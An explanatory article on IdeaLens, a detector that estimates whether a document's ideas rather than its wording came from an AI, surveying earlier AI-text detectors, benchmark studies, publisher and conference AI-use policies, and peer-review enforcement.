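# IdeaLens and the detection of AI-generated ideas in scientific writing

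## The question IdeaLens tries to answer

IdeaLens is a detector that estimates whether a document's ideas came from a person or an AI, regardless of who wrote the words. Eight researchers at the University of Maryland, Google DeepMind and Simon Fraser University released it with a preprint on 5 October 2026. 网易's *鉴别论文灵感来自AI还是人类，DeepMind科学家找到一种新方法* (2026), a Chinese news article of 15 October, reports that Max Spero, chief executive of the AI-detection company Pangram, told the journal *Science* that IdeaLens was an entirely new kind of detector. Its headline presents IdeaLens as a way to tell whether an academic paper's inspiration came from an AI or a person.

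In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to detect AI ideas in long-form writing generally, not only in scientific writing. They trained the detector on English web documents of at least 500 words in eight formats: academic writing, creative writing, knowledge articles, news, nonfiction, personal "about" pages, personal blogs and user reviews. The body of the 网易 article also mentions these eight formats. Academic writing supplies 71,656 of the 842,301 training documents, about one in twelve. Half of those academic documents have about 1,050 words or fewer, so many are far shorter than a full research paper. Anyone can run a scientific paper through IdeaLens, but good results on web writing in general may not carry over to papers.

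IdeaLens is designed to estimate who decided what a document says, which Rajendhran and colleagues call *idea provenance*. Most detectors of AI text instead use vocabulary and sentence structure to estimate who wrote the words, which they call *prose provenance*.

The difference matters to people who judge papers. Lavinia Marin, who reviews philosophy papers for journals, complained about this problem a few weeks before IdeaLens appeared. Many journals forbid text from large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) but let authors use the same models to "polish" or "clarify" a draft, so AI wording proves little. In *Recognizing LLM-generated ideas*, Marin (2026) argued that reviewers have no way to show an editor that a model contributed to a paper's design and interpretation.

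### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose a marine biologist notices that corals in channels with strong tides survive heat waves better than corals in still lagoons. One hypothesis is that moving water carries off the toxic compounds that build up in overheated coral. A paper about this hypothesis has to cover much more, including which reefs to compare, what else might explain the difference and how widely the conclusion applies.

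Either the biologist or an AI could do this thinking, and either could do the writing, so there are four combinations. The table shows which of these a perfect detector of each kind would *flag*, meaning label as AI.

| Ideas | Words | How the coral paper came about | Prose detector | Idea detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The biologist forms the hypothesis, plans the argument and writes the paper | No flag | No flag |
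| Person | AI | The biologist gives an AI the hypothesis and a complete plan, and the AI writes the paper | Flag | No flag |
| AI | Person | An AI proposes the hypothesis and plans the argument, and the biologist writes the paper from scratch | No flag | Flag |
| AI | AI | An AI proposes the hypothesis, plans the argument and writes the paper | Flag | Flag |

When the same party supplies the ideas and writes the prose, an idea detector and a prose detector should agree. A test made up only of such documents therefore cannot show whether a detector responds to ideas or to wording, because either kind would get a perfect score. The test needs documents with *mixed authorship*, where the ideas come from one source and the prose from another. If the biologist planned the paper and an AI wrote it up, a prose detector would be right to flag the wording, but an editor would be wrong to take that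 flag as proof that the AI had come up with the ideas.

Most real collaborations are less clear-cut than those in the table, where the label depends on the biologist supplying a "complete plan". If the biologist had typed in only the hypothesis, the AI would have picked the comparisons, the caveats and the conclusion. Rajendhran and colleagues face this problem in their own test documents, which an AI wrote from prompts of increasing detail. They count the ideas as the AI's if the prompt gave little more than a topic, and as the person's if it contained a person's full outline and an instruction to add nothing. For the prompts in between, they say that no correct yes-or-no label exists. The share of these documents that IdeaLens flagged fell from 95% with only a topic to 7% with a full human outline.

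The reverse case has the same difficulty and is probably more common in science. An AI may suggest that water flow protects coral, but if the biologist then dives, takes measurements and finds that the effect holds for only two of five species, that finding did not come from the AI. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore class papers that people wrote from an AI's research idea as mixed. IdeaLens itself has only two possible outputs, human and AI, which they list as a limitation. They note that when people and models keep revising each other's ideas, it is unclear how finely to divide the credit.

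### What counts as an idea

Rajendhran and colleagues define a document's ideas as "what its author decided to say", such as its claims, events and organisation, as opposed to the words that express them. They base this on a theory of writing that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981, in which *planning* generates and arranges the content, *translating* puts it into sentences, and *reviewing* checks and changes the result. If the coral paper answers the objection that tidal channels are also cooler, the decisions to answer it and to do so before presenting any measurements are part of planning. Choosing whether to open the passage with "One might object" or "A sceptic could say" is part of translating.

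Flower and Hayes thought that any of these three processes could start during any other, rather than following in sequence. As Thomson (2026) reminds academic writers in *the process of writing*, people plan in the middle of a sentence and revise before they have written a word. Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, later removed planning from the model as a separate process, arguing that a written plan is itself a piece of writing. Whoever writes one has to set goals, think of ideas, judge them, find language for them and write it down. Rajendhran and colleagues cite this later paper alongside the original to support separating planning from translating, which is a little awkward because the later paper no longer treats planning as a separate process.

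That probably doesn't invalidate the definition. IdeaLens needs a distinction between the content and the wording of a finished document, and that distinction holds even if the writer settled both at the same moment. Two people can make the same claim about corals in entirely different sentences. The word "decided" is harder to defend. If the objection about cooler water occurs to a writer only during drafting, whoever does the drafting gets the chance to think of it. A biologist who hands the drafting to an AI therefore hands over some of the deciding too, unless the AI keeps strictly to the plan. Hayes notes that some writers do all their planning before they begin, while others plan as they write. Separating ideas from prose suits the first group much better.

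A scientist may also use "idea" more narrowly, to mean the hypothesis or the method. Much research on AI and scientific ideas uses the word this way. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that LLMs had derived from the scientists' own preprints. They rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and whether they would favour adopting it. These ratings suit a hypothesis but would make little sense for the order of a paper's sections. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) also focused on ideas in the narrower sense in an earlier attempt at detection, *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*. They asked whether one can still tell human from LLM-generated scientific ideas after repeated paraphrasing.

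IdeaLens treats the hypothesis as one piece of content among many. It works from an *outline* rather than the document itself. The outline is an ordered list of short descriptions of each part's content and purpose. In a sample of 1,000 academic documents from the training data, the median outline had 16 items. The coral hypothesis might be one or two of them. Most of the rest would cover the background, earlier studies, objections and limitations, which all count as ideas under the definition.

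IdeaLens gives one verdict for the whole document, not a separate one for the hypothesis, so its verdict could differ from a scientist's own sense of whose idea the paper was. If a biologist came up with an original hypothesis and let an AI supply everything else, IdeaLens might flag the paper, and the flag would be defensible under the authors' definition. IdeaLens could also fail to flag a paper whose hypothesis came from an AI if a person had thought through the rest alone.

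The broad definition is more useful for some purposes. Marin's list of the marks of LLM reasoning begins with vague claims about gaps in the scholarship that nobody could prove or disprove, followed by references to earlier studies that the author never names. Both are choices about what to say, so they would survive a complete rewording, and neither depends on who first thought of the hypothesis. A reviewer who complains about these marks is asking roughly what IdeaLens is meant to estimate, which is a different question from who deserves credit for a discovery, the one an editor might need to settle.

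### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

IdeaLens estimates the probability that a document's ideas came from an AI. It flags the document if this probability, called the *score*, is above a *threshold* of 86.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues give the example of an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal*, which scored 98.3% and was flagged. They add that the score is a model's prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the piece. A document that scored 80% would pass as human, even though IdeaLens rates an AI source as much more likely than a human one.

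They set the threshold this high so that the detector would label only 1% of human documents as AI. To find that point, they ran it on 80,000 documents set aside for the purpose, 10,000 in each format, all of which count as human in their data. The same method gave a threshold of about 40% for ProseLens, a companion model trained on the original text of the same documents. A score of 60% therefore means "human" from IdeaLens and "AI" from ProseLens, so anyone comparing the two models has to compare their verdicts rather than their scores. The public demo of IdeaLens runs both models and gives separate results for a text's ideas and its prose.

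Two rates describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. Suppose that, in a hypothetical test on 100 papers with AI ideas and 100 with human ideas, an idea detector flags 90 of the AI group and 1 of the human group. Its *detection rate*, the share of papers with AI ideas that it catches, is 90%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of papers with human ideas that it wrongly flags, is 1%. Moving the threshold changes both rates together. A lower threshold might catch 97 of the AI group but wrongly flag 6 of the human group, while a higher one might flag no human papers but catch only 70 of the AI group. A detection rate means very little without its false positive rate, since a detector that flagged every paper would have a detection rate of 100%.

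What counts as a false positive depends on the kind of detector. If the biologist plans the coral paper and the AI writes it, flagging the paper is correct for a prose detector but a false positive for an idea detector. The 1% false positive rate holds for the pooled web documents that Rajendhran and colleagues used to set the threshold. They warn that it may not hold for other kinds of text, so they measure it again on each test set.

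Even with a false positive rate of 1%, far more than 1% of flags can be wrong if few papers have AI ideas. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 20 have AI ideas, and uses the detector that catches 90 in 100 and wrongly flags 1 in 100. It will flag 18 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980, so about 10 of the 28 flagged papers will contain their authors' own ideas. If 500 of the 1,000 papers had AI ideas, it would flag 450 of them and wrongly flag only 5 of the rest.

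## From detecting AI wording to looking past it, 2023 to mid-2026

Work on prose detectors began several years before IdeaLens, and the best of them now wrongly flag far fewer than 1 in 100 human documents. Most of that progress was in recognising AI wording. From 2025, a few groups began trying to separate a text's content from its wording.

### Measuring how predictable the words are

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one, usually a likely one. Early detectors therefore ran a finished text through a language model and flagged it if the model gave its words a high average probability. But people write predictable sentences too, especially in abstracts and methods sections, so the average alone is an unreliable sign of AI writing.

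*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a comparison between a text and slightly altered copies of it. Suppose the text includes the sentence "Tidal currents may carry toxins away from heated coral". A small language model swaps a few words, producing copies such as "Tidal currents could carry toxins away from warmed coral". The model suspected of writing the text then scores the original and the copies. If $p(x)$ is the probability that this model gives the original text $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is an altered copy, the detector computes

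$$\log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde{x})$$

and flags the text if the difference is large. A model's own text tends to sit near a peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely. Changes to a person's text don't lower its probability so consistently.

On AI-generated news articles, this method beat the best earlier test of the same type by more than 0.1 in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the method needs the suspected model's probabilities and has to rewrite each passage many times. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids much of that work by looking at the probability of each word given the words before it.

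Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two language models in place of the one suspected of writing the text. It also corrects for the effect of unusual prompts. If someone asks an AI for an article about corals that file tax returns, the words will be improbable under any model that wasn't given the request, and a simple test will misclassify the article as human. Binoculars therefore divides the text's surprise value under one model by the two models' *cross-perplexity*, which measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same passage are under the other. An AI article on an odd subject should still be unsurprising relative to that baseline. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) identifies cross-perplexity as the basis of the method.

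All these tests measure surprise, but a text can be surprising because of its phrasing or its claims. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoupling Content and Expression* that a single perplexity figure can't separate the two. An unusual hypothesis in dull prose could get the same score as a dull hypothesis in unusual prose.

### Learning from examples

Pangram, described in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), instead uses a neural network trained on texts labelled human or AI to find whatever patterns separate them. To reduce false positives, Emi and Spero looked for human documents that the network wrongly flagged as AI, had an AI write a counterpart to each one, called a "synthetic mirror", and trained the network again on both. Because each mirror covers the same subject as its original, the network can't tell them apart by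 subject alone.

Emi and Spero reported that Pangram's error rates across ten kinds of text were more than 38 times lower than those of DetectGPT-style tests and leading commercial rivals. In an outside audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram's error rates were close to zero, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

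Neither label of a yes-or-no classifier fits a text that a person wrote and an AI revised. Katherine Thai and colleagues built EditLens, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, to estimate how much an AI edited a text. According to Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection*, the company prompts AI models to edit human texts to various degrees, up to rewriting them in a different style or tone, and trains the network on these texts to recognise the degree of AI involvement. The version that supplied IdeaLens's training labels converts the result into a score from 0 to 1, according to its model card, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026). A score up to 0.25 means human, a score of at least 0.75 means AI, and the two bands between them mean light and moderate AI assistance.

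Such a detector can find plenty of evidence in vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. *MixDetect* (2026) measures AI editing word by word. It multiplies the share of a text that an AI edited by how heavily the AI edited it. The result correlates closely with EditLens's scores (0.91 to 0.94), but it doesn't show who came up with the argument.

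### How good prose detection is in 2026

Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that the detector has a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human document in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI text. These figures come from the company's own benchmarks, as The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* notes. An outside study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), supports the low false positive rate. It ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, chosen so that any flag would probably be an error, and the detector flagged two.

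Missed AI text is a bigger problem, particularly in science. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of three commercial detectors, including Pangram 3.3.2 but not the Pangram 4 version. Epoch AI collected 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. Three AI models read five passages by each author and wrote a new piece in the same style. The models also wrote on the same topics from a prompt of a few words, with no author to imitate.

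| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages from a simple prompt missed | AI imitations missed, all genres | AI imitations missed, scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The scientific column is based on 99 passages, so the differences between detectors there mean little. The difference between genres is much larger. Pangram missed 25 of the 99 scientific imitations but only one of the 99 fiction imitations. It did worst on scientific passages by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, missing 16 of 33. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

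AI-written text is even harder to detect in mathematics. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on AI-written proofs, using text extracted from PDFs, and the detector caught only 32% of them. Resetting its threshold to allow a false positive rate of 0.1% raised this to 66%.

Detectors also struggle with new models. In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and updated it. The same month, FICS's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026) reported that a simple change to the model generating the text made commercial detectors useless. Patrick Traynor of the University of Florida concluded that nobody should use them to decide cases that affect people's careers. That work came out before Pangram 4, which the company says catches 98.8% of text from 13 common "humanizers",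 tools that disguise AI writing. However, Epoch AI got scientific text past the detectors without any special tool, using only five samples of an author's writing.

### Why better prose detection doesn't settle the question

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested Pangram on human abstracts that an AI had reworked, but they differ on which verdicts were mistakes. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used abstracts rewritten by AI. Pangram 3.3.2 labelled between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of them fully human, which the study counts as misses. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used abstracts lightly edited by AI. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, which the study treats as a risk of false accusation.

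The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the editing prompts and the rules for counting a flag differ. Some of the recent abstracts may also have had AI help before the experiment. But in both studies Pangram flagged more than half of the reworked abstracts and passed the rest. One study counts the abstracts it passed as errors, and the other counts the ones it flagged. An editor who forbids AI wording would agree with the first study, while one who allows polishing and cares only whether the scientist did the thinking would agree with the second.

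More accurate prose detection can't satisfy the second editor, since it would still flag a scientist's own argument in AI wording along with papers that an AI planned and wrote alone. Grading the amount of editing doesn't help much either. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) note that EditLens may give similar scores to a human peer review that an AI has fully polished and to one that an AI made up. Rajendhran and colleagues similarly found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of a set of human essays after an AI made minor corrections and 94.3% after an AI rewrote them while keeping the content.

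### Stripping the wording away

One response is to put everything into AI prose, so that wording no longer separates the two groups. Shahriar and colleagues did this with scientific ideas, which they define as proposed solutions to a research problem. They took 846 papers published at five leading computer science conferences from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. An AI model extracted the research problem from the first two pages of each paper, and a model then proposed its own solution. The same model summarised both the paper and the AI's proposal in three paragraphs. Four further rounds of paraphrasing followed, in styles ranging from detailed and technical to simple enough for a non-expert.

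The researchers trained eight kinds of classifier to tell the human ideas from the AI ones after each round. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that group that are correct. Guessing would score about 50. The best classifier, which also saw the research problem, scored 92.3 on the first summaries but only 63.2 after the last round. Across all classifiers, performance fell by an average of 25.4%.

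Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the classifiers relied heavily on surface language. A very simple model scored 77% on the first summaries, and words such as "adaptive", "hybrid" and "dynamically" were strongly associated with the AI ideas. But repeated paraphrasing can remove content as well as style. The chain of paraphrases included brief summaries and versions for non-experts, which leave out the technical details where two solutions to the same problem are most likely to differ. Some of the decline may therefore reflect ideas that had become vaguer, and the experiment can't show how much. The comparison was also uneven, because the human ideas had survived experiments and peer review at a top conference, while the AI ideas were first proposals.

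Bao and colleagues tried to measure content and wording side by side. They built a test collection called HART with four versions of each text:

- the human original
- the human text after an AI polished or restructured it
- a text that an AI wrote from the title or prompt alone
- that AI text again, after rewording to make it look human

The texts include student essays, stories, news in five languages and the introductions of scientific papers.

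Their method uses GPT-4o to isolate the content of each text by simplifying it while preserving its meaning. For example, a story about a woman who spots a stray puppy, reads its collar and takes it home becomes one plain sentence. Fast-DetectGPT scores the simplified version to represent the content and the original to represent the wording. A small classifier then combines the two scores.

The combination raised AUROC for detecting AI content, whatever the wording, from 0.711 to 0.855 across the English texts and from 0.718 to 0.915 for the scientific introductions alone. This is good evidence that content carries a usable signal, but far from enough to accuse anyone. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of texts with human content, the method caught only 59% of those with AI content. Restructuring also complicates the labels, because Bao and colleagues count a text as human in content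 even if an AI reorganised it, whereas Rajendhran and colleagues treat organisation as one of the ideas. *Triospect* (2026) continued this work with another detector that measures content and expression separately.

### Peer reviews as an easier case

Peer reviews suit this research well. Conferences have published thousands of reviews written before ChatGPT, and some conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their prose but not to judge the paper. Reviewers also all have the same task, which is to assess a particular paper.

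Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoNUTS*, assembled 315,535 reviews produced in six ways and sorted into three groups. The human group contains human-written reviews that were left unchanged, polished by an AI, or translated by an AI into Chinese and back. The AI group contains AI-written reviews and versions of them paraphrased by a different model. For the mixed group, an AI received a human review and the paper under review, cut redundant material and added points the reviewer had missed.

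Their detector, CoCoDet, is trained to sort reviews into these three groups and to predict who supplied the content and which model family supplied the style. If Gemini polishes a review that Qwen3 wrote, for example, the correct labels are Qwen3 for content and Gemini for style. CoCoDet reached an average F1 of 98.2 and misclassified only 1.3% of the reviews in the human group. Binoculars, at its standard threshold, flagged 16% of that group and caught 74% of the AI group.

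The training and test reviews came from the same collection and used the same AI models and prompts, so the score of 98.2 would probably be lower on reviews from elsewhere. The separate labels for content and style also matter less than one would expect from the design, since removing either one lowered F1 by only about half a point. Most of the performance seems to come from the many examples of polished human reviews labeled "human".

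Duarte and colleagues made more direct use of the shared request. Their detector, Sem-Detect, splits a review into claims and compares them with the claims in three AI reviews of the same paper. These reference reviews give the paper the same score as the review under test, so a difference in verdict can't distort the comparison. A model converts each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector finds each claim's closest match in the AI reviews. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average closest match was typically about 0.73 for AI reviews and 0.64 for human ones. Human reviews stayed at about 0.64 after an AI had polished them. It seems that AI models tend to raise the same points about a paper and that polishing leaves a person's more unusual points in place.

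Sem-Detect combines these matches with ordinary measures of wording to classify reviews as human, AI-polished or fully AI. It recognised 91% of the fully AI reviews and mistook fewer than 3.5% of the AI-polished human ones for fully AI. It also labelled 35% of the untouched human reviews as polished, which would be a serious error in a tool for detecting AI prose but is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether the judgements are a human's or an AI's. Its detection rate fell to 67% on reviews by AI models absent from its training data.

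When Duarte and colleagues ran both detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI and Sem-Detect only 5%. Nobody knows the true figure. Many of the reviews that the detectors classed differently may be human assessments in AI prose, but Sem-Detect also tends to label uncertain cases "polished", so its 5% could easily be too low.

This comparison is hard to extend to research papers. Anyone can give an AI a manuscript, ask for a review, and get a result similar to what a lazy reviewer would have obtained. But only the biologist knows what she might have asked an AI for the coral paper. A request for hypotheses about heat-resistant coral would produce different reference ideas from a request to explain her measurements.

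### The shortage of realistic examples

All of these projects had to create the cases they wanted to study. Shahriar and colleagues stopped at 846 papers mainly because generating and repeatedly paraphrasing the ideas was expensive. Bao and colleagues spent about $5,000 on HART, including $2,000 on human editing. AI wrote or processed about 280,000 of the reviews in CoCoNUTS. Sem-Detect also needs the reviewed paper and a matching set of AI reviews each time it checks a new review.

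Besides money, realism is a difficulty. In these collections, an AI polishes a text under a prompt that tells it to preserve the meaning. A real author might accept a better example, drop an objection and ask for a stronger conclusion, all in one sitting. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that detectors trained on simulated collaborations may not work on real ones. The simulations are weakest for cases where a person writes up an AI's ideas. Earlier collections represented these cases with AI text that a person had edited or a tool had disguised, so much of the AI's wording could remain.

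Documents whose ideas and words come from the same source are much easier to get. Huge numbers of human ones exist from before ChatGPT, and an AI can produce the others on demand. But a detector trained on them can get every label right from the wording alone. Rajendhran and colleagues kept these labels but gave the detector an outline of each document instead of its text. Making the outlines cost money, and the whole collection came to about $66,400 for roughly a million documents, or less than 7 cents each, compared with about 16 cents for each of HART's 32,000 texts.

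## Rules that turn on who had the idea, up to September 2026

While a few groups were learning to separate ideas from wording, AI wording became normal in science. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that AI had helped to write or edit 89% of biomedical papers by December 2025. An editor therefore learns very little about such a paper from finding AI wording in it. Publishers and conferences have started to ask instead what the AI did, and some of their rules now depend on who had the idea.

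### How common AI wording is

Holzwarth and colleagues studied 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, a US government archive of open-access biomedical articles, published from 2017 to 2025. They started from 379 words that fit any subject and became unusually frequent after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". To estimate the share of papers that would contain each word if nobody used AI, they fitted a straight line to the share that contained it from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025.

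In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the line predicted 33%. The gap of 17 points understates AI use, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers with AI help, and let $p_{\text{human}}$ and $p_{\text{AI}}$ be the shares of unassisted and assisted papers that contain the word. The observed share is then

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}} + \beta\,p_{\text{AI}}$$

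Nobody can observe $p_{\text{AI}}$ directly, but it can't be more than 1, which sets a minimum for $\beta$:

$$\beta \ge \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}}$$

For "these", the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. To get closer to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. If nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one, $p_{\text{AI}}$ is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. On simulated data, this method came within two percentage points of the true share.

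AI helped with at least part of an estimated 77% of full papers in 2025 and 89% in December. These figures don't mean that AI wrote most of the text. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

The weak point is the assumption that the human share follows a straight line. The researchers used one set of words to compare countries. At least one of these words already appeared in 83% of papers in 2022, and in 95% in 2025, which gave an estimate of 68% for 2025. If people's own habits had raised the human share to 88%, the same formula would give only about 58%. The simulation can't rule this out, because it takes the human share as known. People may be picking up the words AI uses most, or avoiding them. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall (2026) found that some of these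 terms became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept spreading, based on 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. The exact figure of 89% is therefore uncertain. But Holzwarth and colleagues also cite a survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance, so it's hard to doubt that most biomedical papers now contain some AI-assisted writing.

The method estimates AI wording across a whole collection of papers and can't identify individual ones. Its estimates suggest that a rule against AI wording would most affect scientists in countries where most people aren't native English speakers. The 2025 estimate was 72% for those countries and 37% for the rest, with South Korea at 85% and the UK at 28%. Many of the scientists with AI wording in their papers are probably using AI to write up their own findings in a second language.

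Few authors disclose that they used AI. The American Association for Cancer Research ran Pangram on manuscripts that its journals received in the first half of 2025. According to Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*, Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, but authors had disclosed using AI in only 9% of all submissions. Some who didn't disclose it may have been hiding it, while others may not have thought that polishing was worth declaring.

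### What authors may do, and what they must disclose

Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, sorts uses of AI into three levels of risk, according to an August 2026 summary on the website of one of its journals (*Springer Nature journal policies*, 2026). Green uses, such as polishing the language, add no new intellectual content. Amber uses, such as suggesting an experimental approach, may add some, so authors have to check the result and disclose the help. Red uses are forbidden. The first example is generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions "and presenting them as human-derived", and another is using an LLM for a paper's core reasoning without disclosure.

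Both examples involve concealment. If an AI proposed the hypothesis about tides and coral and the biologist said so in her paper, neither example would apply to her, but she would still have to satisfy Springer Nature's general principle that AI must not determine a paper's conclusions.

Elsevier is more welcoming. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) announced the publisher's revised rules on 18 August, although the policy itself is dated June 2026. The policy, *Generative AI policies for journals*, lists identifying research gaps and generating ideas among the tasks for which authors may use AI. It also requires the manuscript to reflect the author's "own analysis, interpretation, insights and ideas". Taken literally, these two provisions conflict, since an idea from an AI didn't start as the author's own. Elsevier seems to resolve this by treating an idea as the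 author's own if the author has checked, edited and adapted it, wherever it came from.

For its 2026 meeting, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of an LLM. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 gives the clearest list, which covers 28 research tasks. The policy requires disclosure for 12 of them and recommends it for the other 16. Authors must report an AI's help with hypotheses, but they don't have to report that it drafted parts of the paper.

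| What the AI does | Springer Nature | Elsevier | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishes the language | Allowed; disclosure encouraged | Allowed; disclosure required beyond basic corrections | Disclosure recommended |
| Helps to draft the text | Allowed with oversight and disclosure | Allowed with disclosure if the author makes a genuine intellectual contribution | Disclosure recommended |
| Suggests a structure | Allowed; disclosure encouraged | Allowed with disclosure | Disclosure recommended |
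| Suggests methods | Allowed with oversight and disclosure | Allowed; description required in the methods section | Disclosure required |
| Proposes a hypothesis | Forbidden to present it as a person's | Allowed with disclosure; the paper must still reflect the author's own ideas | Disclosure required |

Rajendhran and colleagues cite the Springer Nature and ICLR policies as examples of rules that depend on who came up with the ideas. They are right about the general direction, but none of the three policies simply bans AI ideas. Even if a detector correctly found that an AI supplied a paper's ideas, the editor would also have to read what the author disclosed to tell whether the paper broke the rules.

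The rules also use a narrower notion of an idea than IdeaLens, which counts a document's organisation among its ideas. Springer Nature puts suggesting a structure in its lowest risk category, and ICLR only recommends disclosing it. An author could therefore let an AI arrange a paper, comply fully with either policy, and still give an idea detector some reason to flag it. ICLR also has different disclosure rules for two kinds of scientific idea that a chatbot could easily offer in the same reply. Disclosure is optional if the AI identifies a gap, such as by telling the biologist that nobody has studied coral in tidal channels, but compulsory if it proposes a hypothesis, such as that moving water might carry off toxins.

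The IdeaLens paper includes an AI-use statement that largely follows ICLR's categories. The paper reports that coding agents implemented most of the experimental code and often gave feedback on the project, and that its authors also used AI for brainstorming. An editor can learn much more from this statement than from a single verdict of "human" or "AI".

Not every recent rule has shifted its focus from writing to ideas. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS told authors in 2025 that they needn't declare AI used only for writing, editing or formatting, so long as it didn't affect the method, rigour or originality of the research. But for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write substantially all of the text themselves and limited AI to copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers thought that heavy use of AI had little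 benefit in argumentative work. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 178 submissions to that track, or 18.4%, without review. They looked for papers in which Pangram had flagged at least half of the short passages, and also checked authors' declarations and patterns of submission.

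Other publishers are more wary of acting on a detector's output. 网易 reports that Wiley has added a detector to its submission system to look for undisclosed AI use, but warns editors about false positives and tells them not to base decisions mainly on the result. Because the detector looks for AI-generated text, an editor who suspects that AI generated a paper's hypothesis without disclosure has even less evidence. Elsevier, though, tells authors to keep records of their AI use, which editors can ask to see.

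### Peer review and the limits of enforcement

Rules for reviewers come closest to testing who did the thinking. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, used two policies at once. One banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest key points or outline the review. Under the second policy, reviewers could submit a review worded entirely by AI as long as the judgements were their own.

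Many reviewers broke these rules. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 participants anonymously after the reviewing ended. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, often because of their workload or because they weren't sure what was allowed. The true figures may be higher, since Pangram classed only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, and it rarely mistakes human text for AI.

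The organisers had randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies, and the acceptance rates were almost the same, at 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviewers in both groups used AI in ways the rules forbade, so this result doesn't show that AI judgements are harmless.

Saha and colleagues asked whether prose detectors could enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing. They began with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had AI models write more reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. For some, the model saw only the paper and reviewing instructions. For others, it expanded a human reviewer's main points to about four times their length. For the kind the rule would permit, it improved the grammar, flow and clarity of a complete human review.

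Saha and colleagues then tested five detectors. On the harder part of the collection, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram 3.0 labelled 3.1% of the permitted reviews "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. These counts are lenient because they treated every "mixed" verdict as not AI. The risk also depended on which model polished the review. Pangram labelled as AI 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model.

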